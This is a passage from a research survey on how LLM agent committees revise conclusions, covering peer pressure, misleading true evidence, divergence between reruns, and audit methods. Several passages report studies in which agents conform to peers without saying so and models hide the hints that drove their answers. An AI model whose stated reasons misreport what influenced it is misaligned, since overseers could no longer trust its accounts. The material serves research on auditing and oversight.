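| Remedy | Honest agents accepting the claim | Claims that all honest agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Labels on official sources | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% | 76.3% |
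| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

Agents read a refutation that sits among many false articles only if it ranks in the top three search results, which probably explains much of the gap between the last two rows. The reminder did little, perhaps because an agent that follows it carefully still finds several articles supporting the claim.

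Agents don't always accept the truth when they receive it, either. In Yan and colleagues' groups with a lying witness, fewer than 45% of the agents that had received both the true and the false account voted for the truth.

### Asking a peer for evidence

A committee can require its members to cite sources for their claims. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) has agents forecast an event from partly different documents and tells them that other analysts will ignore any argument without a citation. If an agent cites a private document in the first round, every agent can read it in full in the second. The agents see one another's arguments but not their probabilities, so a revised forecast is more likely to come from the documents than from conformity.

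Without such a rule, agents may have no source to check because they receive only a peer's answer, as they did in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*.

### Looking a claim up before changing an answer

Several fact-checking systems combine discussion with search. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), each debater rewrites its search query after reading its opponent's latest answer, so a disagreement leads to a new search. If the debaters still disagree at the end, a judge takes into account how faithfully their answers reflect the documents. *MAD-Fact* (2025) sets out rules for three agents over two rounds. One rule makes every agent search before it first speaks, while the others let agents decide for themselves whether to search. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that a system of specialised agents with search beat four simpler methods on six of seven tasks.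 That comparison measured the quality of the verdicts and can't separate the effect of searching from that of dividing up the work.

The closest comparison between a committee and a lone agent comes from Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*. Their committee, called a Tribunal, works only from quotations:

1. Two agents separately propose findings for or against a claim, each with a quotation from a source.
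2. A program checks that the quotation really appears in the source.
3. An auditor, also a language model, reads the quotation without knowing which side proposed it, and judges whether it supports or refutes the claim.
4. The program accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's, and derives the verdict from the accepted findings. If it accepts none, the committee abstains.

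An early test on 100 claims used the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for every role. A lone judge got 50 claims right, and letting it search again and give a second verdict didn't change which ones it got right. The committee, which could search during its hearings, got 47 right with about twelve times as many calls to the model. The three-claim difference could easily be chance, and the judge was a weak baseline, since answering "refuted" every time would have got 66 right.

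The main experiment removed search and gave the lone judge and every committee member the same passages for 300 new claims. The judge got 186 right and the committee 164, mostly because the committee abstained on 132. Using the committee's verdict when it reached one and the judge's verdict otherwise raised the total to 195.

This second opinion turned 16 wrong verdicts into right ones and 7 right ones into wrong ones. Pavlíček and colleagues got almost the same result (17 corrected and 7 made wrong) when they asked the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took a vote. Repeated attempts by one agent therefore did as much as the group's roles, quotations and audit, for about the same number of tokens.

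A real quotation can also be irrelevant. In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues gave the committee only passages written for other claims, and it still reached a verdict on 38 of 300 claims. One claim was that a year of being vegan saves 365 animals. Both proposers accurately quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365, and the auditor agreed that it refuted the claim. The lone judge gave no verdict on that claim but gave verdicts on 43 others in this test.

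### Stating in advance what would justify a change

Hu asked a model to commit, before it saw its peers' answers, to what would justify changing its own. A judge from the same model family then compared each revision with that commitment. The judge flagged about 37% of 76 harmful revisions as violations.

The commitment didn't prevent the revisions. The model changed 31.4% of its answers without a request for a commitment, 29.1% with a neutrally worded request, and 40.2% when the wording hinted at change. The method may help find suspicious revisions afterwards, but Hu does not report how many beneficial revisions the judge would have flagged. A method that flags 37% of both kinds could not tell them apart. Hu calls the result preliminary because it comes from one run of one small model and no person checked the judge's decisions.

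Hu argues that retrieved documents or an outside checker would help more, because they add information before the agent revises, but leaves testing them to future work. Nee and colleagues propose, but also do not test, having each agent list the evidence it wants before it sees its peers' answers and later name the exact evidence behind any change.

No experiment seems to have compared how often a committee and a lone agent revise their conclusions when both can request sources under the same conditions. Pavlíček and colleagues come closest, but they compare right and wrong verdicts rather than answers before and after a request. A proper test would give the committee and the lone agent the same searchable documents and the same number of requests, and record each answer just before and just after a source arrives. It would also need the solo control in which the lone agent gets everything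 the committee found.

### True evidence for an unsupported conclusion

Asking for sources can expose an invented fact, but it helps less when every source is accurate and the selection is misleading. Suppose one report places a police officer at the start of an attack and another reports the officer's death. Even if both are true, they don't show that the officer was the first to die, but a reader may easily infer this and then remember it as something the reports established.

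Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours about real news events. The models read selected evidence that was true but did not establish the rumour. Twelve of the 14 accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

Adding more readers didn't solve the problem. When five agents read the same material separately and voted, the majority accepted 59.6–75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another agent that reread the material along with all five reports accepted 57.7–69.5%. If the five had each accepted rumours independently with probability 0.72, roughly the average rate, a majority would have accepted 86%. The observed majority rates were lower, which suggests that the same rumours tended to mislead all five and that their agreement was therefore weak evidence.

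The five agents never spoke to one another, and most would have reached the same conclusion alone, so these were not revisions that only a group would make. But a committee that started with the right answer could reverse itself by a large majority after receiving such material, and every citation in its record would check out.

Hu and colleagues had more success with a program that checks whether any single item directly establishes the claim, and warns the agent if none does. Across four models, the warning raised decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But the program doesn't combine several items into one argument, so it found direct support for only 38.8% of the non-rumour claims in a comparison set. A committee that correctly solved a hidden profile could trigger the same warning, since no single fact there establishes the answer.

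## Would the same group change its mind again if the discussion were rerun?

Often, the same group would not change its mind again. Some committees reach the same decision every time they discuss a case, while others, given exactly the same text, depart from their usual decision in nearly half of their runs. We can therefore learn little about what a group tends to do from one observed revision, or about its members from a solo control that runs only once.

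### Why identical runs diverge

The most familiar cause of differences between reruns is sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, because the model then always outputs the most probable token, and this should make every rerun identical.

On shared servers, a group often doesn't change its mind again when the discussion is rerun. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests in one batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of a token's score. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), if two tokens are nearly tied, this change in rounding can determine which one ranks first. Every later token is then generated from a different text.

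A switched token is more likely in a longer output, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, and group discussions produce a lot of text. Suppose five agents exchange 100 messages, and each message has a 1% chance of containing a switched token that affects the outcome. About 63% of discussions would contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Single agents also vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed the same financial data repeatedly, and two runs reached opposite conclusions 12–20% of the time, depending on which of three commercial models they used. *AgentAbstain* (2026) ran each task three times. Kimi K2.5, at temperature zero, had mixed results on 23% of the tasks where it should act and 37% of those where it should decline to act, but its overall score moved by only 3.3 percentage points. A committee's average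 accuracy can also stay stable across reruns while its answers to particular questions change.

Rewording a case can also change the answer. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) found only moderate agreement across paraphrases on whether a lone model held its position or gave in to a challenge.

### Rerunning a committee of five

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, measured how far apart reruns of the same discussion end up. Five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote an argument of at most 110 words and stated its preferences among options A, B and C as three numbers adding up to one. The agents then cast private ballots, and the majority decided. There were 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance. The researchers aimed for 20 runs of each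 committee on each scenario.

For each run, they averaged the five agents' preferences in every round. The distance between runs in round t is then

D(t) = the average of ‖pᵢ(t) − pⱼ(t)‖ over all pairs of runs i and j

where pᵢ(t) is the committee's average preference in run i, and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. If one run averages (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. Twenty runs make 190 such pairs.

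The growth rate, λ, is the slope of a straight line fitted to log D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. If the line fits well, D(t) is multiplied by about e^λ in each round. These are the rates for a question about designing a health system, with commercial models at temperature zero:

| Committee | Growth rate | Implied growth in distance, rounds 3–20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
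| One model, different roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, different roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

The single-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini. The mixed committees used two OpenAI models and one each from Anthropic, Google and xAI. The roles were a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security.

Committees diverged faster on this question when they had roles or mixed models, but the two effects didn't add up when combined. Setting the temperature to zero didn't slow the divergence. On an immigration question, committees with roles had a divergence growth rate of 0.084 at temperature zero and 0.082 at 0.7.

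### What a positive growth rate means

A positive rate means that the runs moved further apart as the discussion went on. Shimao and colleagues interpret it as the exponential divergence of a chaotic system, in which tiny differences multiply until they dominate, but the numbers don't establish that interpretation.

If the committees only drifted at random, in steps of equal size, the distance between them would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and a line fitted to the logarithm of that distance over rounds 3 to 20 would have a slope of 0.051. (The martingale model of discussion also predicts random drift, but with shrinking steps.) If the distance grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds, the slope would be 0.10. All four rates in the table are below 0.10. Shimao and colleagues shuffled the order of the rounds and confirmed that the growth on the immigration question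 wasn't a fluke, but random drift would pass the same check.

The rate also leaves out how far apart the runs are. A distance that grows from 0.01 to 0.05 has a high growth rate and may never affect a vote. To learn whether the decision changed, one has to count decisions, which Shimao and colleagues did for the immigration question:

| GPT-4.1-mini committee, temperature zero | Growth rate | Runs that departed from the most common decision | Median round of first majority |
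|---|---|---|---|
| No roles | 0.005 | 0 of 20 | 1 |
| All five roles | 0.084 | 9 of 20 | 2 |
| Equity role removed | 0.041 | 5 of 20 | 2 |
| Chair role removed | 0.030 | 0 of 20 | 16 |

With all five roles, at least 52% of the pairs of runs ended in different decisions. Without roles, the committee made the same decision in all 20 runs, even at a temperature of 0.7, where its growth rate was positive (0.016). Among committees with all five roles, growth rates ranged from 0.040 to 0.097, and the decision changed in 40–55% of runs, so the growth rate is at best a rough guide to how often a decision changes.

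The last column also shows that quick agreement within a run doesn't make the decision repeatable. Committees with all five roles typically had a majority by round 2, but their final decisions differed between runs. Some papers use "stability" to mean agreement within one discussion. For example, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, stop a discussion once the estimated spread of the judges' accuracy has barely changed for two rounds. In *The Value of Variance* (2026), measures of uncertainty fall as agents discuss for longer. Both findings are compatible with a committee that settles firmly on different answers in different runs.

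### Roles, the chair and memory

The effect of roles is less general than the results on the health and immigration questions suggest. Shimao and colleagues report that committees whose members all use the same model and have no roles generally diverge least, but in their figures for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, roles raised the growth rate in only 6 of the 12 scenarios. The average rate was 0.037 with roles and 0.025 without. On the immigration question, roles raised the rate for all five models tested, so the scenario seems to matter more than the model.

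The effect of mixing models is also hard to interpret, because some models in the mixed committees may have been less steady even without mixing. On the immigration question without roles, committees of only Gemini 2.5 Flash had a growth rate of 0.069, about 15 times that of committees of only GPT-4.1-mini. Adding such a model could make a committee less steady even if diversity itself had no effect. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic puzzles, found that mixed teams were slightly more stable and accurate when they included strong reasoners.

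The chair's role had the clearest effect. When Shimao and colleagues kept the agent but removed its instructions to synthesise the members' views and help them reach a consensus, the growth rate on the immigration question fell from 0.084 to 0.030. It also fell in the four other scenarios, though in three the change was too uncertain to rule out chance. The chair switched its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, and no other role switched more than 0.7 times. An agent instructed to find common ground presumably follows whichever arguments come up, and the others then read its summary.

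Removing the role slowed the committee, which then needed a median of 16 rounds to form a majority. A designer who wants both speed and repeatability might do better to drop all the roles, at least on this question.

Shortening the agents' memory also helped. Agents normally saw the last 15 arguments, or three rounds' worth. Cutting this to three arguments lowered the growth rate in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one lowered it in both scenarios tested. The agents still saw a table of everyone's latest preferences, so they weren't isolated from one another.

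Memory has a similar effect on a single model that is fed only its own output. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted a passage of outside text during the run. When the model could see only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token passage permanently changed the course of the text in about 36% of runs. When it could see the whole history, a passage of that length did so in about 50% of runs, and longer passages did so in 75–80%.

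### Same meaning, different words

Shimao and colleagues also rewrote the immigration case in five styles, such as legal and conversational. Another model rated how closely the versions matched in meaning, and every pair scored at least 8.5 out of 10. The committee discussed the original and each rewrite once. Four of the six discussions ended in option A and two in option B.

The same committee departed from its usual decision in 9 of 20 runs even when the wording was identical, so two departures in six is about what reruns alone would produce and isn't evidence that the wording mattered.

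A deterministic set-up removes this problem, because exact reruns are identical and any difference must come from the wording. Shimao and colleagues used such a set-up and found that discussions started from 20 wordings with the same meaning still drifted apart, often changing the committee's recommendation. One-shot judgments by independent agents were often less sensitive to wording. This suggests that discussion can magnify small differences in wording, but the comparison doesn't show whether a group is needed, because the one-shot agents didn't go through the 20 rounds. A lone agent that kept writing might drift too. In Kaplanski's single-agent loops, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters of meaning about 35% of the time.

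A follow-up paper, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, traced how a single token can redirect a committee. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the health question, using a set-up that reproduced every token when left undisturbed. They then slightly altered the model's internal state at one token and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) when the top two candidate tokens had been nearly tied, and in none of 2,560 when the leading candidate had been well ahead.

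Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the changed discussions run to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the final decision in three. In most of these selected cases, then, the different wording didn't affect the outcome. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for lone agents. Claude Sonnet repeated its decision in 82% of compliance cases but its exact sequence of tool calls in only 44%. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that without a matched lone agent for comparison, they can't say whether the committee amplified anything.

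### Are committees ever steadier than their members?

No other team seems to have repeated the committee experiment, but an independent one asked whether interaction amplifies sensitivity to wording. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They gave agents the same persona in either a plain or a more descriptive form, and compared the effect of this change in two settings:

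A = (effect when two agents play each other) − (average effect against opponents that follow fixed rules)

For GPT-5.2, the change of form shifted cooperation by 27 percentage points against fixed opponents and by 75 points between two agents, so the amplification (A) was 48 points. It was 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −9 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cooperation shifted less between two agents than against fixed opponents. Some of the amplification may arise because both players had the new wording when two agents played each other, but only one did against a fixed opponent.

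Voting without discussion is a more dependable way to keep a group's verdict stable. If each of three judges independently has a 20% chance of changing its verdict on a reworded case, the majority verdict changes only about 10% of the time. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that four judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases, which is roughly consistent with the independence assumed here. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that majority votes made judging systems more robust. Voting would help less with copies of one model or members that have discussed the case, because their errors are correlated.

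Discussion sometimes reduces variation between runs. In *MADIAVE* (2025), a round of debate slightly narrowed the spread of accuracy for three stronger models, but for a weaker one the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.9 points. On hard arithmetic, Bertalanič and Fortuna's committees of Ministral agents were more consistent than isolated agents correcting themselves, but they got most of the answers wrong. The committees scored 18%, 21% and 23% in three runs, while the isolated agents scored 44%, 55% and 46%.

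A group that reaches the same conclusion on every rerun may also have stopped responding to things that should affect it. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) asked agents representing different clinic staff to rate the importance of waiting times, idle time and overtime. Discussion could make the agents less responsive to the clinic's conditions and erase the differences between roles, whereas averaging their separate ratings kept those differences.

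### Counting revisions instead of pointing to one

Because both committees and lone agents vary, a group-only revision has to be stated as a difference in rates:

excess revision = (share of committee runs that revise) − (share of solo runs that revise)

The solo runs need the same decision rule as the committee, applied to the members' separate answers. Kaplanski's results show how much subtracting a baseline can matter. Up to 67% of runs with inserted text ended differently from an undisturbed twin, but 35% of undisturbed pairs also differed, so the text accounted for only about 32 points.

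Researchers also need to record the answer the group started with in each run. If two reruns end in different decisions, the group may have kept its starting answer both times and revised nothing. Shimao and colleagues' counts of final decisions can't distinguish this from a change of mind during the discussion.

A small number of runs can't reliably show whether a committee revises more often than solo controls. If the committee revises in 9 of 20 runs and the solo controls in 5 of 20, the difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 5.

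Rerunning a discussion many times with one prompt wording isn't enough to estimate how often the group revises its conclusion across wordings. If the true revision rate averages 45% but varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points, a hundred runs of one wording estimate the average with a standard error of about 21 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of wording. Five runs of each of 20 wordings also total a hundred, but reduce the standard error to about 6 points.

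## How can a group's change of conclusion be audited?

Comparing revision rates can show that a committee changes its conclusion more often than its members would alone, but not why. Reading the transcript may not explain the change either, because very different causes can produce the same transcript.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a member answers yes, reads four messages arguing for no, and then writes that its colleagues have made good points and the answer is no. It may have switched because one of the messages exposed a mistake in its reasoning, or because it was outnumbered. It might also have switched even without the messages.

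Telling these apart takes extra runs, such as those in which Hao and colleagues had agents answer again with and without their peers' messages. Their 5,200 cases divide up as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it saw nothing from its peers | 37% | Chance |
| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers | 18% | Numbers |
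| Kept it in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the peers' reasoning | 9% | Reasons |
| Never changed | 32% | |
| Other patterns | 3% | |

The labels in the last column are approximate. Each condition ran only once per case, so some agents counted under "numbers" or "reasons" may have switched by chance.

Knowing how many peers disagree can be enough to change an agent's answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents only what percentage of their peers disagreed with them on a yes-or-no question, with no arguments. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched once more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched even when only a minority did. Both models are old, and newer ones may have different thresholds.

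Expressions of agreement are also a poor guide, because they depend on the tone the prompt asks for. In Qian's committees, members reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when the instructions were friendly and in 10–19% when they were hostile. Yet members of two-agent committees switched options in only 4–5% of turns.

Unanimity can also overstate the support for a conclusion. Batra and colleagues had groups of three agents discuss questions they had disagreed on. After twelve rounds, the groups corrected errors only as well as 1.02–1.07 independent voters would, compared with 1.70–2.10 for agents that spent the same number of rounds alone.

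### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An agent may settle on its new answer before it writes the argument for it. To test this, Batra and colleagues stopped agents just after they had read the round's message, before they wrote any reasoning, and made them answer at once. Among agents that went on to change their answers, these are the shares that already gave the new answer at that point:

| Model | In discussion | Alone |
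|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the changes made in discussion, the agent would have given the new answer without writing its argument for it. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer made little difference for Qwen, the only model tested this way.

The agents may have been persuaded by their peers' reasoning, which they had just read, rather than copying blindly. Seeing only a peer's final answer multiplied Qwen's odds of preferring that answer to its own by about 1.8, while seeing the reasoning with the final answer removed multiplied them by about 3.7. Reasoning usually reveals the answer it leads to, so the second figure probably includes some of the effect of seeing the answer.

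Agents that follow their peers often don't say so. In the groups with three planted agents that Huang and colleagues recorded, members who privately held the planted false answer endorsed it in 34.3% of their messages, ignored it in 36.6%, hedged in 21.2%, and rejected it in 7.4%. These figures measure whether an agent voices its new answer, which is easier than stating that its peers were the reason for it.

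Tests on single models come closer to measuring whether a model admits what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* describes the usual method, in which researchers plant a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that an authority favours one option, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In a committee, the other members' answers are such a cue. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), an earlier study by Anthropic found that reasoning models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time when the hint had influenced their answer.

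Agents that give in can also keep traces of their first view. *Silent Dissent* measured this with questions that have an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Peers unanimously answered Rome, and the researchers checked whether the model's internal activity still pointed to Spain. In agents that gave in, the original middle step appeared among the 100 top-ranked words more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 to 24 points in two other models, and 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B. But a model can work out Spain from the question alone, so this doesn't prove that the agent still believed its first answer.

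Changing a stated reason and checking whether the answer changes is safer than asking the agent whether the reason mattered. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that researchers have cut explanations short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a step that contradicts it, then has the agent continue from there. If the answer rarely changes, the original step probably did not produce it.

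### An audit in six steps

These steps test the possible causes one by one:

1. Record each member's private answer before the discussion and after every round. If the conclusion changes while all the answers stay the same, persuasion can't explain the change, and the cause must lie in the decision rule or its other inputs.
2. Run matched solo controls, many times. These can rule out that the members would have changed their answers anyway.
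3. Replay the discussion without one member or one message. If the committee still changes its conclusion as often, that contribution wasn't necessary.
4. Repeat the discussions and the controls with reworded cases. This can rule out that the change depends on a single phrasing.
5. Recompute the conclusion from the recorded answers under other decision rules. If they all give the same new conclusion, the choice of rule doesn't explain the change.
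6. Trace each cited fact to its origin. This can rule out that members relied on an invented fact, or counted one source several times because several members repeated it.

An auditor with little money can recompute the conclusion and trace the facts right after recording the answers, because neither step requires new discussions.

### Recording answers and running controls

Private answers should come from separate calls whose replies never enter the discussion. The wording of the private question can also affect the answers. Huang and colleagues first asked agents to answer from their knowledge and the discussion, which an agent could take as a request to summarise the group's view. When they asked for the agent's own view instead, the share of agents giving the false answer at the end fell from 58.8% to 53.1%.

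Another method saves a call by having each agent write its position, confidence and reasoning in one reply, then passing on only the reasoning. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) uses this method. Because the agent writes its private position together with its public argument, the two may match more closely than they otherwise would.

The record has to include everything the decision rule uses. A committee that votes on premises has to record each member's view of each premise, and one that breaks ties by confidence has to record the confidence figures. Changes in wording can't replace this record, because the groups that Arman tested could vary their arguments widely while keeping the same conclusion.

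The solo controls must match the committee in whether the agent can see its earlier answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to unanimous peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own first answer, and on 89% when a placeholder hid it.

The auditor can add a control that shows a member only its peers' answers, to separate the effect of how many peers gave an answer from the effect of their reasons. If evidence was spread among the members, the auditor can also add a solo control that gives one member all of it.

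### Replaying a discussion without one message

An auditor can replay a discussion from just before a message, with that message deleted or edited, and let the agents continue. A single replay is weak evidence of the message's effect, because the outcome might have differed even without the change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore resamples a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

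If a run can be reproduced exactly, an auditor can first check that an unedited replay gives the original transcript, as Shimao and Khern-am-nuai did. If not, the auditor should compare edited replays with many unedited ones.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) counts deleting messages as reducing a response if the response becomes at most half as common and the 95% intervals before and after don't overlap. The researchers also delete random messages to check that the effect comes from the chosen messages and not from having less text.

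Deleting one message at a time can miss a cause. If either of two messages is enough to reverse the committee's conclusion, deleting just one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant. Deleting both prevents the reversal, so one solution is to delete messages in groups. Another is to estimate each message's Shapley value, as *Causal Agent Replay* does. This value is the message's average effect when the messages are put back one at a time, taken over every possible order. In this example, whichever of the two messages is put back first has the whole effect, so each gets half the credit.

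Even a clear result shows only what happens when a message is missing. It does not show how the agent used the message or whether another message could have had the same effect.

An auditor can also edit a message instead of deleting it. When Batra and colleagues added a description of the peer who wrote a message, all three of their models responded more to the peer's track record than to its status. A peer described as a professor with a poor record persuaded them less than a peer with no description. If a committee gives its members titles or roles, an auditor can swap these between messages to test whether they influenced the result.

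### How much could solo changes explain?

Suppose a committee of five starts with a unanimous yes and ends with a majority for no in 30 of 200 runs, or 15%. When each member runs alone 200 times, the answer changes in 40 of the 1,000 runs, or 4%. Could these solo changes explain the committee's reversals?

If the members changed their conclusions independently, at least three would do so in only about 0.06% of runs. But something they share, such as a quirk of the model, could make them change together.

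It is possible to set a ceiling without assuming anything about how the changes are related. The average number of changes per run is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. Each reversal uses up at least three changes, so reversals can occur in at most 0.2/3 = 6.7% of runs. The general formula, an application of Markov's inequality, is

P(at least m of n members change) ≤ np/m

where p is the members' average rate of change when alone. The committee would reach the ceiling only if changes always came in groups of exactly three. If all five members always changed together, the rate would be 4%.

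The 95% interval for the committee's 15% reversal rate is about 11 to 21%, and the upper end for the solo rate is 5.4%. Using that upper end raises the ceiling on reversals without interaction to 5 × 0.054/3 = 9%, still below the committee's lower end of 11%, so interaction contributed to the reversals. At the measured rates, interaction accounts for at least 8.3 of the 15 percentage points, or a little over half of the reversals. The calculation doesn't show which reversals these were, or whether the members responded to good arguments or just to one another's answers.

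These intervals treat every run as independent, but runs that share a question and wording tend to give similar results. If the runs used only ten wordings, with 20 committee runs and 100 solo runs of each, and results within a wording had a correlation of 0.1, the committee's interval would widen to about 8–25% and the upper end for the solo rate would rise to about 10%. The ceiling would then be 17%, well above the committee's lower figure of 8%, so the same counts would no longer be enough to conclude that interaction contributed. If the same number of runs were spread over 100 wordings, the ceiling would be about 10.1% and the committee's lower figure about 10.5%, which would be just enough to support that conclusion.

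Batra and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole questions, with all their runs, when they calculate intervals. The same method works for wordings.

Interaction may still have caused a committee's reversals even if their rate is below the ceiling. If a committee reversed in 5% of runs, the ceiling couldn't rule out solo changes as the cause, even though independent members would almost never produce that rate. The ceiling is also less useful for a committee that starts divided. If three members say yes and two say no, a reversal requires only one change in the majority, so a solo change rate of 4% per member could account for reversals in up to 12% of runs.

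### The Belief Engine

Instead of reconstructing why an agent changed its mind, a developer can build the agent so that each change leaves a record. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, do this by taking the agent's position out of the language model's hands. A separate program extracts the arguments from each message and stores each one with its source, the side it supports, a strength from 0 to 1, and a flag for whether it currently counts. It then calculates the agent's position:

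L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ), position = 2/(1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Here pᵢ is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and sᵢ is its strength. The weight γᵢ has one value, called anchoring, for arguments the agent starts with and another, called uptake, for those it hears later. The position runs from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour). The language model receives this position and writes a message to match.

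For example, an agent might start with one argument in favour, of strength 0.8, with anchoring of 0.5 and uptake of 0.4. Its L is ln 1.4 = 0.34, which gives a position of 0.17. An opposing argument of strength 0.9 subtracts ln 1.36 = 0.31 from L and lowers the position to 0.01. Another opposing argument, of strength 0.5, subtracts ln 1.2 = 0.18 and lowers the position to −0.08. An auditor can therefore see from the record which argument reversed the agent's position and what would have happened without it.

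The program also guards against counting one argument several times. If two arguments on the same side are very similar, it counts only the stronger one but keeps the other on file. In a controlled test, repeating equivalent evidence three or five times left the position unchanged.

In debates about compulsory voting, GPT-4o-mini agents that began strongly in favour finished at +0.81 when uptake was set low and at −0.49 when it was set high. Another model scored the positions expressed in the written messages, and its scores correlated at 0.96 with the assigned positions.

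Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this audits the program's rule, not how a language model forms opinions. It can't explain a revision in an ordinary committee after the fact. The strength scores can also be unreliable. Scores from a language model had almost no correlation with human ratings of argument quality (0.09), while scores from a classifier trained on similar ratings did much better (0.72). A record can therefore show the arithmetic exactly even when the scores it starts from are poor. Every experiment either had two agents or treated a discussion as if it had two, so the method remains untested on committees.

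### POIROT

Agents can also help trace what went wrong in their own system. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), every agent in a failed session reviewed its own conduct and that of the others, then voted privately on which components had caused the failure. Each agent could name several components or none, and a program added up the votes.

In one test, twelve agents ran a simulated trading firm and the researchers planted a fault in one of them. The table gives the share of 102 sessions in which each method identified the faulty agent:

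| Model | One outside judge | Vote after own review | Vote after reading everyone's reviews | Vote after also questioning one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

Sharing the reviews before the vote lowered accuracy for all three models. Most reviews mentioned a conspicuous but harmless error in the firm's data feed. After reading them, many agents added the analyst who used that feed to their list of suspects, without removing the real culprit. In 82% of the GPT-OSS 120B votes, the agent kept the culprit and added an innocent component. The analyst could then match or overtake the culprit in the count. An auditor who checked only whether agents had dropped the culprit would have missed why the group's conclusion changed.

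The harm depended on the setting. Sharing reviews made no significant difference in a simulated rehabilitation clinic or on a set of shorter failure logs, neither of which had such an obvious distraction. In the clinic, the questioning lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points.

The comparison with the outside judge probably makes POIROT look better than it is. The program that counted the votes was given the number of components at fault and picked that many, while the judge apparently had to work out the number itself. This doesn't affect the comparison between independent and shared reviews, because the votes in both were counted the same way.

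POIROT's formula gives slightly more weight to the votes of agents that blame themselves, but recomputing the results with all votes weighted equally changed none of them.

POIROT is designed to find faults, but a group can change its conclusion without making a mistake. Still, an auditor who asks members why their group changed its conclusion should collect their accounts separately, before any of them reads the others'.

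### Costs and limits

A full audit takes far more computing than the discussion it examines. A committee of five that answers once and then discusses for three rounds makes 20 calls to the model, or 40 with a private question after each answer. In the worked example, 200 committee runs would take 8,000 calls, and the 1,000 solo runs would take another 4,000. Removing each member in turn, with 200 runs each time, would add 16,000. The total would be 28,000 calls for one question, not counting any replays with single messages removed.

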